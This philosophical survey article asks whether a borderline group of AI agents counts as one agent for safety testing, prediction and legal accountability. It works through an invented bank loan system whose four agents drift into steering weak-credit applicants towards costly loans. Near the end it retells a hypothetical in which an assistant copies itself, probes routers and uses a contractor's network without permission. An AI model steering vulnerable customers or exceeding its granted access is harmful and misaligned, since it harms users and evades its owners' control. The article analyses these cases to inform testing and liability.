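# Whether to treat a borderline group of AI agents as one agent, for oversight and for responsibility

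## When a group of AI agents is a borderline case

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. It can book a flight or change code, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only describe how to do so. Developers increasingly build systems from several agents that divide a task, share information and act together. It is often unclear how many agents such a system contains. Ten cooperating agents might count as ten agents, as one large agent, or as ten plus an eleventh made up of the others. The count can matter to a laboratory testing the system for dangerous behaviour, an analyst trying to predict what it will do, and a court deciding who is responsible for harm.

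Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that definitions of agency vary with their purpose. It is often enough to define an agent as a system that has goals and a picture of its surroundings, and acts on that picture to reach its goals. Chai and Railton break this down into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, expecting better or worse results from the available actions, choosing among those actions, planning over time, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva that swims towards light and picks a spot on a reef has several of them to a small degree, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while a grain of sand in a current has none.

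An AI collective is a group of AI agents whose actions are linked. Some collectives may also be group agents, which are agents in their own right, with goals and judgements that may differ from their members'. The usual human example is a corporation, which can keep following a strategy that most of its employees dislike and can outlast them all.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) describe a very small example, the actor-critic system, which is a common design for machines that learn from reward. One component, the critic, learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, picks the actions that the critic rates highly. The critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high ratings, so neither aims at the reward itself. Yet the pair behaves like a single agent seeking reward, and Jørgensen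 and colleagues prove that a model with one such agent faithfully reproduces what the two components do together.

### From one model to agents of several companies

The simplest case is one language model that calls tools. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in code. An agent in this sense is often just a model running in a loop, where it acts, reads the tool's output, and acts again. Tools such as a search engine or a calculator have no goals of their own, so there is clearly at most one agent here.

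In the next case, an orchestrator splits a task among sub-agents and combines their results. It decides how to split the task only after seeing it, since it is hard to know in advance, for instance, how many files a software change will touch. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, describes a sub-agent as taking on a delegated task within a single session, working in a separate context window and returning the result. Claude Code also offers agent teams, which Anthropic recommends for work that needs discussion. Each teammate is a separate instance of the model, and the teammates coordinate through messages and a shared task list. Although all these agents come from one company, it is less obvious than in the previous case how many agents to count. A sub-agent that exists for two minutes and reports only to the orchestrator looks like part of a larger agent, while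 teammates that challenge each other's findings look more like separate agents working together.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements that are looser than a single agent or an orchestrator with its delegates. In a swarm, agents communicate constantly as they work towards a shared goal, with no central coordinator. In a distributed task force, the agents have little or no shared goal. Each has an ongoing job, in personnel, finance or IT support, for example, and deals with the others when their jobs overlap. The paper assumes throughout that one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed.

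At the far end of the range, that assumption does not hold, and agents from different companies meet at run time. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google's common rules for such meetings. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists what it can do. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and exchanges messages about it until it is done. The two need not share any memory or tools. In Google's example, a hiring manager's agent gets candidates from several specialised agents, and another agent later helps with background checks. A group like this can form for a single task and then dissolve.

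### An invented case: the loan system

The hard cases lie in the middle. The following example is invented, but its setting is realistic enough because groups of language-model agents already perform tasks in finance, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025).

A bank uses four AI agents to handle 10,000 loan applications a month. The orchestrator, from company A, calls a document checker from company B, a credit scorer from company C and a customer negotiator from company D. All four read from and write to a shared memory. Over time, the group begins to steer applicants with weak credit towards costly loans, although nobody instructed any of the agents to do this.

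This could happen even if each agent only took steps that made sense given its instructions. Suppose the negotiator records which offers customers accept. Applicants with weak credit have few alternatives, so they accept expensive offers more often than one might expect. The orchestrator, instructed to complete applications, uses this record and starts suggesting the expensive loan when it passes such applicants to the negotiator. The negotiator then closes more of these applications, which adds to the record and reinforces the pattern.

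There are reasons to count the loan system as one agent. Its components work on a single task and share a memory, everything passes through one hub, and the system has a steady direction that no component has by itself. But four companies built the components, each component has its own instructions, and the bank could replace any of them next week. The system is organized like an orchestrator with sub-agents, but its components come from different developers, like those of agents that meet on the open network.

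### Two ways of being borderline

The loan system could be a borderline case in either of two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls relative and absolute. In a relative borderline case, the question is clear but the means of answering it are incomplete. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can remove some of the doubt by calculating his body mass index. In an absolute borderline case, no inquiry would help because the question itself is incomplete. For example, no examination of the body will settle whether cutting one head off a two-headed man is a decapitation.

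The loan system may be a borderline case only because nobody has investigated it enough. The bank sees a drift towards expensive loans but does not know what sustains it. To find out, it could erase the shared memory and watch whether the drift returns, replace D's negotiator with a rival product, or cap the fee on the expensive loan and see whether weak applicants are moved to another expensive product. The drift would look like the pursuit of an end if it returned by a new route after each change, and like a side effect if it disappeared when the first file was erased.

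*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers statistical measures of whether a group of agents works as an integrated unit or a loose aggregate. The measures test for synergy, roughly information that the agents carry jointly but none carries alone. According to the paper, more work is needed to establish when such synergy arises across tasks and measures, so a bank that applied them today might not get a clear answer.

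Now suppose the bank has complete logs and has run every experiment anyone can think of. The drift came back after the memory wipe, but not after the bank replaced the negotiator. The memory contains a detailed description of each applicant but nothing like a plan. The agents correct one another's mistakes about documents but never about prices. Everyone accepts these findings, yet people still disagree about whether the group is one agent, and more evidence would not settle the disagreement.

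In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) distinguishes two ways a word can be vague. "Tall" has a single scale and leaves only the threshold open, while a word like "intelligent" also leaves open which qualities count and how to weigh them. "Agent" seems to be like "intelligent". On Chai and Railton's account it has seven dimensions, with the threshold on each still to be set, and for groups there is at least one more dimension, how cohesive the group is. Jørgensen and colleagues, who propose a formal test of collective agency, also treat it as a matter of degree. Philosophers disagree even about small human groups. When bystanders form a chain to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer, some count the chain as an agent for as long as it lasts, while others refuse because it has no single system of belief and desire.

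Some philosophers deny that the question is incomplete in such cases. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary, but that no one can know where it lies. If they are right, there is a fact about whether the loan system is one agent, but it would be of little use to the bank because no investigation could reveal it.

What the bank should do next depends on why it is in doubt. If it doesn't know the facts, an experiment may be worth running, and in the meantime the bank faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty. If the facts are known but the concept of a single agent doesn't settle the case, somebody has to draw a line. The bank could stipulate that agents with a shared memory count as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a stipulation strictly speaking changes the topic to one that merely sounds the same, and one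 can judge it only by whether it is simple, stays close to established usage and proves fruitful.

Real cases probably mix the two kinds of doubt. Égré thinks vague words typically work this way, so someone who judges that Safia is tall is often unsure both of Safia's height and of how tall a person must be to count as tall. With the loan system, nobody knows exactly how integrated the four agents are, or how integrated they must be to count as one agent.

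### What the answer is for

If a good line is a fruitful one, it matters what people want the line for. Égré observes that even an image classifier, which gives each picture a probability of belonging to a class, needs a threshold for applying the label. He adds that the choice of threshold depends partly on what is useful. People want to apply the label "one agent" to AI collectives for at least three purposes, and each purpose allows both over-attribution, which is treating a collective as one agent when it is not, and under-attribution, which is failing to treat it as one when it is.

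When the purpose is to test for dangerous behaviour, someone has to decide before the loan system goes into service whether to test its four agents separately or together. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe may not be safe as a group. The size of the group may matter too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports experiments in which the strength and form of a group's bias changed with the number of agents, though not in simple proportion. If testers wrongly treat the loan system as four unconnected agents, all four can pass and the system can go into service with the steering undetected, because the steering arises only between the agents.

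Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what a system does by saying what it is trying to achieve. If the loan system as a whole aims to sell expensive loans, the bank should expect it to find a way round a new fee cap. Otherwise, the cap may well solve the problem. An analyst who gets this wrong will either look for a hidden plan when the only fault is a bad record in the memory, or repair one agent while the other three restore the pattern.

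Someone is accountable for an outcome if they must explain it, bear its consequences or put it right. For an applicant with a ruinous loan, the candidates include the bank, the four companies, the people who work for them and, for anyone who takes group agency literally enough, the system itself. A wrong answer can leave the applicant with nobody to turn to, because the bank blames the system or each company shows that its own agent did as instructed. Whether the law would treat the four agents as one system is a separate question that depends on legal definitions.

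The question also comes up at different times for these purposes, and the people answering it have different evidence. A tester needs an answer before deployment and can run the system repeatedly. An analyst observes the system while it is working. A court considers the question after harm has occurred, using logs and contracts, and must reach a decision even if the concept of an agent does not settle the matter.

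### Five positions

Five positions compete over what to do with a case like the loan system:

- Whether a group is an agent is one question, and the same test should settle it for safety testing, for prediction and for accountability.
- The answer depends on the purpose, so the loan system may count as one agent in a safety test and as several when a court assigns responsibility.
- Where doubt remains, overseers should treat the group as an agent as a precaution.
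- Calling the group an agent does harm of its own, because it hides the people who built, bought and ran the system.
- Duties to repair harm do not need an agent, and the bank or its suppliers can owe the applicants a remedy whether or not the four agents are one and whether or not anybody is to blame.

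## The view that one test should serve every purpose

On this view, whether the loan system is one agent is a fact about the system. The bank should establish that fact before deciding how to test the system, what behaviour to expect from it and who should answer for the harm. A tester and a judge may have different reasons for asking, but if the tester counts one agent and the judge counts four, at least one of them is wrong.

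List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there is a fact about whether a group is an agent. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as a rational actor with a goal, usually profit, and some scholars of international relations treat states the same way. List argues that these explanations need the group's goal. If the best explanation of something's behaviour needs a certain property, we have reason to believe the property is real, at least until a better theory comes along. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. List concludes that some groups really are agents. Pedestrians on a street are not, and List thinks workers on strike are not either, because in both cases the individuals' own aims explain what happens.

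List's definition of an agent is close to the one given earlier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that if people can usefully predict something's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, that makes it an agent. List treats successful prediction only as good evidence of agency, so an analyst could predict a group well by treating it as an agent and still be wrong to call it one.

### How a group's judgement can differ from its members'

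An obvious objection is that talk of a group's beliefs is just shorthand for the beliefs of its members. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, answers with a problem from legal theory. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if his negligence caused the injury and he had a duty of care towards the victim. The judges vote as follows.

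| | Did negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges accept each premise, but two of the three reject the conclusion that follows from the premises, so the majority is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. If the court counts the votes on the conclusion, the defendant goes free. If it counts the votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, its judgement is consistent, but two of its three members think that judgement is wrong.

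Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. In another of his examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to fund safety measures. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the measures would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet two of the three accept each point, so a chairperson who took a vote on each would have to announce that the group is in favour.

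A group can't avoid the problem by voting on one question at a time. It will eventually face a question whose answer follows from positions it has already taken. The members can vote afresh and risk contradicting those positions, accept the answer that follows from them, or keep the new vote and give up one of the old positions. No procedure guarantees both that the group is consistent and that it always agrees with most of its members.

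Pettit argues that groups with a purpose will generally choose consistency. Their judgements then depend on their procedures as well as their members, so two courts with identical judges could reach opposite verdicts. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard such a group as an agent in its own right. They accept that the members' attitudes, taken together, determine the group's attitudes, but they claim that one generally cannot work out the group's view on a question from the members' views on that same question.

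The dilemma undermines the idea that a group's view is shorthand for the majority's, but it doesn't by itself show that there is an extra agent. A spreadsheet that counted the judges' votes on the premises would produce the same consistent verdict, and nobody would call the spreadsheet an agent. An agent would also have to act on the verdict and keep acting sensibly as circumstances change.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) starts from purposive flexibility, the ability to pursue a goal across varied circumstances by adjusting to each. A sunflower that turns with the sun has too little of this flexibility to be an agent, but a robot that sets fallen cups and bottles upright on a table, whatever their size and position, has enough. Bystanders who form a chain to rescue a swimmer lack it as a group, he argues, because the way they are organised doesn't determine what they would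 have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the person in danger had been on a crumbling cliff.

The other four elements concern how human beings form such a group. The members must knowingly go along with their parts, even if unwillingly, like someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving. They follow the guidance of a spokesperson they have authorised, or of a common voice they construct by some procedure. The group can then make commitments and honour them.

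It isn't clear how much of this carries over to software. Pettit allows that an ant colony is an agent made up of agents, although the ants behave more or less mechanically and don't acquiesce in anything. If the bank's four agents are like ants, the bank may only need to look for flexibility. If they are more like employees, the bank should also ask whether the group can keep a promise. The orchestrator could assure the bank that the steering will stop, but the bank would have little reason to trust that assurance if the negotiator went on consulting its record and offering the expensive loan. So the loan system might be an agent by the standard for colonies but not by the standard for companies, and someone who wants a single test has to say which standard applies.

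### What responsibility requires beyond agency

Even if a group is clearly an agent, that does not settle who is responsible. According to List, an entity is fit to bear responsibility only if it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond to those judgements. It must also have the information needed to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it, and have control over what it chooses. Most animals, for example, are agents but fail the first condition.

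List's main human example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap. But List warns against concluding that an entity is responsible because it would be convenient if it were. A hurricane isn't responsible for the enormous damage it can do, even when hardly any human is to blame. Establishing the facts first is perhaps most attractive in cases like these, because it stops people from holding an entity responsible just because they need someone to blame.

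In List's view, some companies meet the three conditions because they have ethics committees and compliance departments through which outsiders can challenge a decision with reasons. In 2021 List thought that existing AI systems did not meet them but saw no obstacle in principle. The loan system would probably still fall short. A language model asked about the steering could no doubt explain what is wrong with it, but the first condition also requires a response to that judgement, and nothing in the system connects the judgement to the loans it offers. The bank would have to look for responsibility among the people who knowingly operated the system, those who authorised its use and those who designed it.

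List doubts that these people's combined responsibility will always be as great as the harm seems to warrant. He proposes that regulators license autonomous AI systems for high-stakes settings only if the systems themselves are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on the responsibility in full. Otherwise, companies could delegate risky decisions to a system and then plead that "the algorithm did it".

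In this form, the view that one test should serve every purpose still lets the bank test the loan system as a single agent while denying that the system can be liable, because liability requires more than agency. But the bank must give the same answer for both purposes about whether the system is an agent. To answer that question, it needs a way to measure agency, which List's definition of an agent does not include.

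### A test based on prediction

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when modelling it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does. This puts them closer to Dennett than to List, and they do not claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency.

The analysis begins with a causal game, a diagram in which arrows show how variables influence one another. The variables represent decisions, chance events and payoffs. Each variable is paired with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its inputs. The mechanism for a decision is the decision-maker's policy. Arrows between mechanisms show how a policy would change if the surroundings, or somebody else's policy, were different.

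Jørgensen and colleagues then define an agent by its policy. A policy belongs to an agent with a certain goal if, however the rest of the system is set, a rational pursuer of that goal could choose it. They usually take "rational" to mean that the policy is a best response, one with the highest expected payoff given what everyone else is doing. Anything satisfies this definition for some goal. A stone, for example, is a rational agent if its goal gives every outcome the same value, since it can't do better by behaving differently. Describing the stone this way doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in at least some circumstances.

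The last component is causal abstraction, which relates a detailed model to a simpler one through a dictionary that translates values and interventions from the first into the second. The abstraction is valid if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and making it in the simpler model. This must hold for every intervention in the dictionary, and also when nobody intervenes. If a valid simpler model has a single agent where the detailed one has several, those agents form a collective agent.

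The main example is the actor-critic system. A standard method for reading incentives off a diagram of the system suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, yet the system as a whole plainly seems to have one. Earlier researchers had suggested redrawing the pair as a single agent that seeks reward, but had not shown what justified this.

An example with invented numbers shows why it works. Suppose a bad state brings a reward 20% of the time and a good state brings it 90% of the time. Action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.1, and action 1 with probability 0.8. An accurate critic rates action 0 at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 and action 1 at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the actor chooses action 1. A single reward-seeking agent would compare the same two numbers and choose the same action. If someone swaps the effects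 of the two actions, the critic's ratings swap too, and both models switch to action 0. The proof by Jørgensen and colleagues covers every setting of these probabilities. Their dictionary has no entry for the critic, however, so if someone made the critic overrate a bad action, the single-agent model could not predict that the pair would stop seeking reward.

### How well one agent stands in for many voters

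Most real groups will match a single agent only approximately, and Jørgensen and colleagues use a simulation of voting to measure how closely. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each choose a level of pollution. A citizen's payoff is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. A simpler model leaves out the citizens and treats each country as a single agent with a payoff of the same form.

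The researchers then reduced the citizens' preference for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested its predictions on 500 new interventions. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels seen without any intervention.

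They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total payoff. Under median voting, the country picks the middle of the citizens' preferred levels. Under the third rule, it picks a citizen at random and adopts that citizen's preferred level.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are modelled as agents | Reduction in error |
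|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The ranking makes intuitive sense, since a country that follows a different person each time seems less like an agent than one with a steady way of combining everyone's wishes. But the last column does not directly measure agency. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that countries using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism match the single-agent model exactly, so the missing 5% comes from imperfect training. The random dictator scores low because nobody can predict which citizen will be picked, even though in each draw the country behaves just like one rational agent, the citizen who was picked.

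### What the bank would need to show

To apply the test to the loan system, the bank would first have to name a candidate goal, such as "earn as much as possible from applicants with weak credit". It would then use this goal to predict how the system should respond to changes the system has not yet faced, and make those changes. Two such changes are the fee cap and the arrival of a cheaper lender. If applicants began to refuse the expensive loan, a system with this goal should lower the price just enough to keep them.

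The most useful change would be one for which rival explanations predict different results. The bank could make the expensive loan unprofitable while applicants go on accepting it as readily as before. A system that pursued profit would drop the loan. If the orchestrator merely follows the negotiator's record of which offers customers accept, the steering would continue, because that record doesn't include profits. The bank could then reject the goal of profit, but it would not yet know that the system is four separate agents. The four might still behave like one agent whose goal is to complete applications. According to List, disagreement among members does not count against a group's agency, so the agents' different instructions would not rule this out either.

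Logs alone could not supply this evidence, because they record only what happened under the actual conditions. The bank would need a working copy of the system, simulated applicants who behave realistically, and permission from four companies to alter their components. Each trial would have to run long enough for the memory to fill again. The voting simulation took 1,500 interventions and a few minutes on a laptop. A comparable study of the loan system would be far slower, and a tester running it for only a week before launch might miss a drift that takes months.

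The bank would also have to choose how to model the memory, and at least two descriptions fit the same software. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system. If the bank treats the memory as an input that four unchanging models read, their policies never change, and the result seems to count against a collective agent. If it instead defines the policy as the behaviour the system settles into after months of use, the policy does change with the customers, and the result no longer applies.

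A group's training can be evidence that its members share a goal, but a shared goal isn't enough for collective agency. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that systems that choose their structure while running have usually done so by prompting fixed models, which leaves the models unchanged. Its own agents instead learn their roles, how to delegate and how to communicate from a reward for the whole organisation. That is better evidence of a group goal than there is for the bank. However, Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each receive 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. Once both have settled on option 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would pick option 1. The single-agent model therefore fails if each agent takes the other's choice as given. If each expects the other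 to adapt to its choice, both pick option 1 and the model holds.

Even a careful answer might not last. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl gave each agent in a group a persona and told it to think about what the others might do. This was enough to turn a loose collection of agents into a group whose members complemented one another in pursuing a goal. If changing the prompts can do that, a verdict on the loan system holds only for the prompts the bank tested, and company D could overturn it with an update. There would still be a fact about the system at any given time, but the bank would have to keep checking it.

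### The missing cut-off

Suppose the bank does all this and finds that predicting no change is off by an average of 10 percentage points on the share of weak applicants who end up with the expensive loan. Treating the system as a single agent cuts the average error to 4 points, a reduction of 60%. Is the loan system one agent?

The exact definition gives a yes or a no, but hardly any real system will satisfy it. For approximate cases, Jørgensen and colleagues say that the right standard depends on the context, and they set no threshold. They judge the voting rules by the size of the error, but think that other applications may call for a different measure of the gap between model and reality. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit also relies on whether it is useful to model a collective as an agent, and says that he has no satisfactory answer yet to what separates a real "superagent" from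 a mere collection of agents.

The missing cut-off would be a minor problem for the single test if AI collectives fell into two well-separated clusters, as a defender might hope. In the voting study, any cut-off between 0 and 88% would separate the first two rules from the random dictator. However, three voting rules in one simulation are too few to show whether AI collectives cluster this way, and borderline collectives are by definition the most likely to fall in between.

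The bank's 60% also depends on what the single-agent model is compared with. The model only has to contain some information to beat a forecast of no change. A model of four agents that each follow their own instructions might reduce the error by 70%. The group's goal would then be hard to defend as real on List's argument, because the explanation would not need it. Jørgensen and colleagues need not draw that conclusion, because they expect a simpler model to leave things out and value it partly because it is easier to use. So two leading accounts of group agency could lead to different conclusions about the loan system from the same data.

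Defenders of a single test reasonably reply that without a common measure, each party will give whichever answer suits it. The bank could tell a safety tester that it has bought four separate products, each of which has passed its own tests, and later tell a court that the system as a whole developed a tendency that none of the suppliers could have foreseen. The bank could not easily make both claims if it had to report the same figure to the tester and the court.

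This is a strong argument for a shared measure, but it doesn't require a shared cut-off. A tester could examine as a unit any system that scores above 30%, and a court could require 90%, perhaps because a wrong answer has different consequences for each. The bank would still have to give them both the same 60%. A shared measure also doesn't protect anyone if the bank can choose how to apply it. The candidate goal, the treatment of the memory, the rival model and the list of interventions all affect the score, so they would have to be fixed before the bank knows which answer it wants. Otherwise, it could get a low score by leaving out the interventions to which the system adapts best.

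## The view that the answer depends on the purpose

People who think the answer depends on the purpose believe that a tester and a court should look at different features of the loan system, rather than apply different cut-offs to the same score, because they use the word "agent" for different purposes. The system could then be one agent in a safety test and several when a court assigns blame, without either the tester or the court being mistaken.

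The word "agent" already has several meanings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes two traditions. In one, an agent is something that acts intentionally, on its beliefs and desires. In the other, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal, as an attorney does for a client. A burglar who works alone is an agent only in the first sense. AI researchers use the word even more loosely. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its decisions affect the world differently. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reminds software engineers that philosophers mean something else by "agency". So two people who know the same facts about the loan system can count different numbers of agents in it just because they use the word differently.

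### Choosing a concept for a job

Philosophers call the assessment and revision of concepts conceptual engineering. An influential early version is Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes as replacing an unclear concept with a more exact one. The first step is to state, with examples, which uses of the old concept matter and for what purpose. The replacement should then be exact, similar enough to the old concept to serve those uses, fruitful for theory, and as simple as the other aims allow. Fruitfulness can outweigh similarity, as when biologists excluded whales from the everyday concept of a fish because a concept without them was more useful for research.

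Carnap's work on confirmation shows how one word can need two replacements. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean that *H* is now likely to be true (P(*H* | *E*) is above some threshold) or that *E* makes *H* more probable than before (P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*)). A blood test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease only in the second sense, since the patient is still probably healthy. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that this absurd result came from confusing the two meanings, since some of the principles concern how probable a hypothesis is and others concern whether its probability has risen.

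The word "agent" can cause the same kind of trouble. It is plausible that anything that flexibly pursues a goal is an agent, and also that any agent can answer for what it does. Together these principles imply that an ant colony can answer for what it does. Someone who distinguishes two meanings of "agent" can accept each principle under a different meaning and avoid this conclusion.

Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, but holding someone responsible is a practical purpose. Haslanger's (2000) method in *Gender and Race* also covers practical purposes. To find out what knowledge is, for example, one can ask what people mean by the word, what kind of thing (if any) they have been talking about, or what the concept is for and which concept would serve that purpose best. Haslanger later called this last approach ameliorative. Those who think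 the answer depends on the purpose take this approach, whereas List, who argues that some groups really are agents, asks what kind of thing people have been talking about.

Haslanger wanted concepts of gender and race that would help fight injustice. She therefore defined gender by social position rather than by anatomy or psychology, with women as the group that society subordinates. She did not claim that this is what people ordinarily mean, and she allowed that other concerns might call for other definitions.

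The philosopher Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, doubts that anyone can revise meanings at will. What a word refers to depends partly on how people introduced it and passed it on, which nobody can now change, and partly on billions of uses over long periods. Nobody knows how these factors combine to determine a meaning. If Cappelen is right, a regulator can't make the English word "agent" mean what testers need it to mean.

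But a regulator can define a term in a testing protocol without changing English, and Haslanger treats introducing a new term as the limiting case of her method. A more serious worry is that a new definition may achieve nothing. Cogburn (2019), reviewing Cappelen's book *Fixing Language*, imagines a government that makes everyone say that embryos are human lives. People would adjust what they say about killing and letting die but otherwise carry on as before, without holding funerals for every fertilised egg that fails to implant. Similarly, a bank that had to call its four agents "one agent" could carry on as before unless the label came with a duty, such as testing the four together.

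### Whether agency depends on a frame

A defender of the single test could reply that choosing a definition doesn't alter what the loan system is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), a paper whose authors are mostly at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices. It starts from a standard definition, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. The paper argues that an observer has to bring in a commitment from outside to apply each of these four conditions, and it calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

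The boundary is the easiest case. When a person feels their way with a stick, an observer can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model, because an agent can appear under one choice of variables and not under another. As the example of the stone showed, one can describe anything as pursuing some goal, so the observer also needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. If any change of output counts as adaptation, then a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive, but it is not if the rule itself has to change. The bank faced this choice when it had to decide whether the shared memory was an input to four unchanging models or part of the system's policy.

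This is a good reason to doubt that the loan system has the same number of agents in every frame, but it doesn't make every count equally good. A passenger's speed has one definite value relative to the train and another relative to the track. Similarly, once the bank has fixed a frame, an experiment can refute a claim about the loan system.

The argument also doesn't show that purposes should determine the frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, and mention predictive or explanatory usefulness, an idea they take from Dennett, as one candidate. If that principle were right for everybody, there would again be a single test. Their examples don't establish their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Two boundaries around a person with a stick can both be plausible even if there is a good reason to prefer one. They offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. To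 conclude that the number of agents depends on the purpose, one must also show that different purposes give good reasons for different frames, which requires examining the purposes one by one.

### Three jobs for the concept of an agent

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) asks Haslanger's kind of question about AI, namely why it would matter whether a system meets the definition of an agent. For the loan system, it matters in three ways.

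| Purpose | What the concept is for | Feature that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Deciding what to run together, so that testers don't miss dangerous behaviour | Joint capability: what the agents can do together but not separately |
| Goal attribution | Predicting how the system will respond to a change | Predictive gain: how much better a model with one agent predicts than a model with several |
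| Accountability | Finding someone who can explain the harm, bear its consequences or put it right | Ability to answer and repair |

For testing, the loan system counts as one agent, because the steering arises only when the agents interact. A tester could check this by sending the same simulated applicants through the full system and through a version in which the four agents share no memory. If only the full system steers weak applicants towards the expensive loan, the four belong in one test. Who built the agents and whether the group has a goal don't matter for this purpose. If the bank later added a marketing agent that wrote to the same memory, the tester might have to include that agent too.

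When the purpose is prediction, the count depends on which model is more accurate. In the invented figures used earlier, a single-agent model reduced the error by 60% and a four-agent model by 70%, so an analyst going by accuracy would count four agents. But even within goal attribution there may be no single count, because the answer can change with the question. A single-agent model may be good enough, and much quicker to use, for predicting what happens after a fee cap. To predict what happens when the bank replaces D's negotiator, the analyst needs a model that includes the negotiator, which the single-agent model leaves out. The single-agent model of the actor-critic system had the same limitation.

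Neither the loan system nor any of its four agents can give a wronged applicant the accountability they need. They have no money for compensation, no procedure for hearing a complaint and no authority to cancel a loan. The bank has all of these, and each supplier has staff who can explain and repair its own component. A court deciding who is accountable would therefore count five organisations and no AI agents. The slogan "one agent for testing, several for blame" is slightly misleading, because the tester is counting groups of programs while the court is counting companies.

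The court's count also depends on existing institutions. An AI system can't pay damages today because it can't own anything, and the law could change that.

### Telling AI agents apart for liability

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes such a change. It begins with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

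Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identification in such a case. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI system to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Thin identity doesn't require an exact count of agents. If all seventeen copies work for the same user, tracing the action to any of them leads to the same person.

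Arbel and colleagues think thin identity isn't enough because the responsible humans may be abroad or bankrupt, and because nobody can check every decision an AI agent makes. They draw an analogy with a shop employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could punish only the employer, it would do nothing to deter the employee, who is best placed to prevent the killings. AI agents already adjust their plans to costs and obstacles, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to respond to penalties too, whether or not they are conscious.

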